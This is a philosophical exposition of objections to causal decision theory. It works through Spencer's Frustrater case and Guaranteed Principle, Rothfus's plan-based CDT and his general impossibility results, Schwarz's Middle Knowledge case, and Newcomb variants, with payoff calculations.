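Spencer objects to CDT with a case in which he thinks the game between earlier and later selves does not excuse it. An envelope holds $40, and boxes A and B hold $100 between them. You may take one of the three. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater put all $100 in B if it predicted you would take A, and in A if it predicted you would take B. If it predicted you would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Whatever probabilities you assign, CDT's values for A and B add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and a causalist never takes the envelope.

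Suppose you must first choose between two rooms. Room 1 pays $35 and Room 2 contains the Frustrater's game. In Spencer's terms, a decision guarantees a sum if you know of a particular option that would pay it, and forces a sum if you know that every option would. So Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35. His Guaranteed Principle is that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount, because extra options can't hurt someone who is sure to choose well among them. The principle covers only perfectly rational agents, since someone who expects to choose badly may be worse off with more options.

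A causalist breaks it. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the $100 is all in A, a 40% chance that it is all in B and a 20% chance of an even split. She also thinks that if one box holds everything, she has only a 20% chance of picking it. Entering Room 2 is then worth

0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26,

so she takes the $35 in Room 1.

Once inside, she would use the same probabilities and value taking A at 0.4 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $50. In the corridor she takes into account that the Frustrater has probably foreseen her choice of box, but inside the room she disregards this. Rothfus's "A plan-based causal decision theory" (2022) traces the violation to this mismatch, which its abstract on PhilPeople calls an "awkward discrepancy" between how causalists value present and future acts. He proposes a version of CDT that values both in the same way. If she values her future choice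 of box as she would a present one, entering Room 2 and taking A is worth $50, entering and taking the envelope is worth $40, and Room 1 is worth $35. She therefore enters Room 2, as the principle requires.

Spencer had considered a reply of this sort and granted that it would remove the conflict if whole plans were options. He denies that they are, because someone in the corridor can only choose a room. Another worry is that satisfying the Guaranteed Principle leaves the plan-based causalist poorer. She enters Room 2 but still won't take the envelope, so with the numbers above she can expect about $26, less than she would have got in Room 1.

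Valuing plans this way can also go wrong when the predictor is friendly. In a case Schwarz calls Middle Knowledge, the left door leads to $7 and the right door leads to a black box and a white box, of which you may take one. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever box she thinks you would take. If you consider each box equally likely to hold the money, going right and taking the black box is worth $5, and so is going right and taking the white one. Going left is therefore the best plan. But if the psychologist is reliable, simply going right is worth nearly $10, since whichever box you took would probably contain the money.

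Rothfus also reports that his version of CDT respects the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's problem but not in every problem. Treating present and future acts alike therefore does not ensure that causalists always respect the principle.

### Results about every theory

In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), Rothfus turns from CDT to decision theories in general. Critics have accused both EDT and CDT of dynamic inconsistency, and those accusations rest on assumptions about what an agent believes. He argues that under the same assumptions, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent as well. The abstract doesn't name the postulates, but Ahmed's Insurance yields a simpler result of the same kind, using two conditions that need not be Rothfus's:

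- Never choose a plan if another would do better whatever is in the opaque box.
- When only a bet is at stake and its result is already settled, bet according to your probabilities.

Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" does better in both columns of the table than taking one box and betting "right". Taking one box and betting "wrong" does better in both than taking both and betting "right". So the condition on plans excludes every plan that ends with a bet on "right". But the condition on bets requires an agent who still thinks the predictor 90% accurate after choosing her boxes to bet "right", so she will abandon whichever plan she picked. EDT avoids this conflict because it violates the condition on plans. Schwarz would question that condition too, since he thinks that in his similar case a causalist choosing between whole plans should be undecided between two that the condition excludes.

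Rothfus surveys several lessons theorists might draw from his result. In Ahmed's Insurance, they could reject one of the two conditions, accept the inconsistency, as Spencer does, or hold, as Autonomy requires, that a rational agent would not see her choice as evidence about the box.

The forthcoming "Deference and Decision" is also about what no theory can have, in its case both deference to a better-informed self and the ban on using events that your evidence rules out. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor provides a short way to derive the conflict for any theory that agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree, though not necessarily the paper's way. Under the ban, changing the payoffs of results that can't happen shouldn't change your choice. Here those payoffs are the $1,001,000 and the $0, so replace them:

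| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking one box is now better whatever the forecast was, and it is also the better news, so CDT and EDT both recommend it. A theory that follows them when they agree takes one box here, and must therefore take one box in the original problem. But a better-informed self who had seen inside the opaque box would take both. (This assumes that the predictor forecast what you would do without looking, so that someone who has looked could still do either.)

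In this example EDT violates the principle of deferring to one's better-informed self. CDT satisfies that principle, but its advice switches from taking both boxes to taking one when only the payoffs of impossible outcomes change, so it violates the ban on using those payoffs. An agent who satisfied Autonomy wouldn't face the conflict here, because she would learn nothing about the forecast from her choice and her evidence would leave all four outcomes possible.

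Rothfus's publications move from repairing CDT to working out which combinations of principles no theory can satisfy, but he need not have given up on the repair. If Autonomy makes causalists consistent, then any assumptions under which CDT is inconsistent must violate Autonomy, so the 2024 result is compatible with his dissertation. He was also giving talks under the 2024 paper's title before he finished the dissertation, so the change is smaller than the publication dates suggest.
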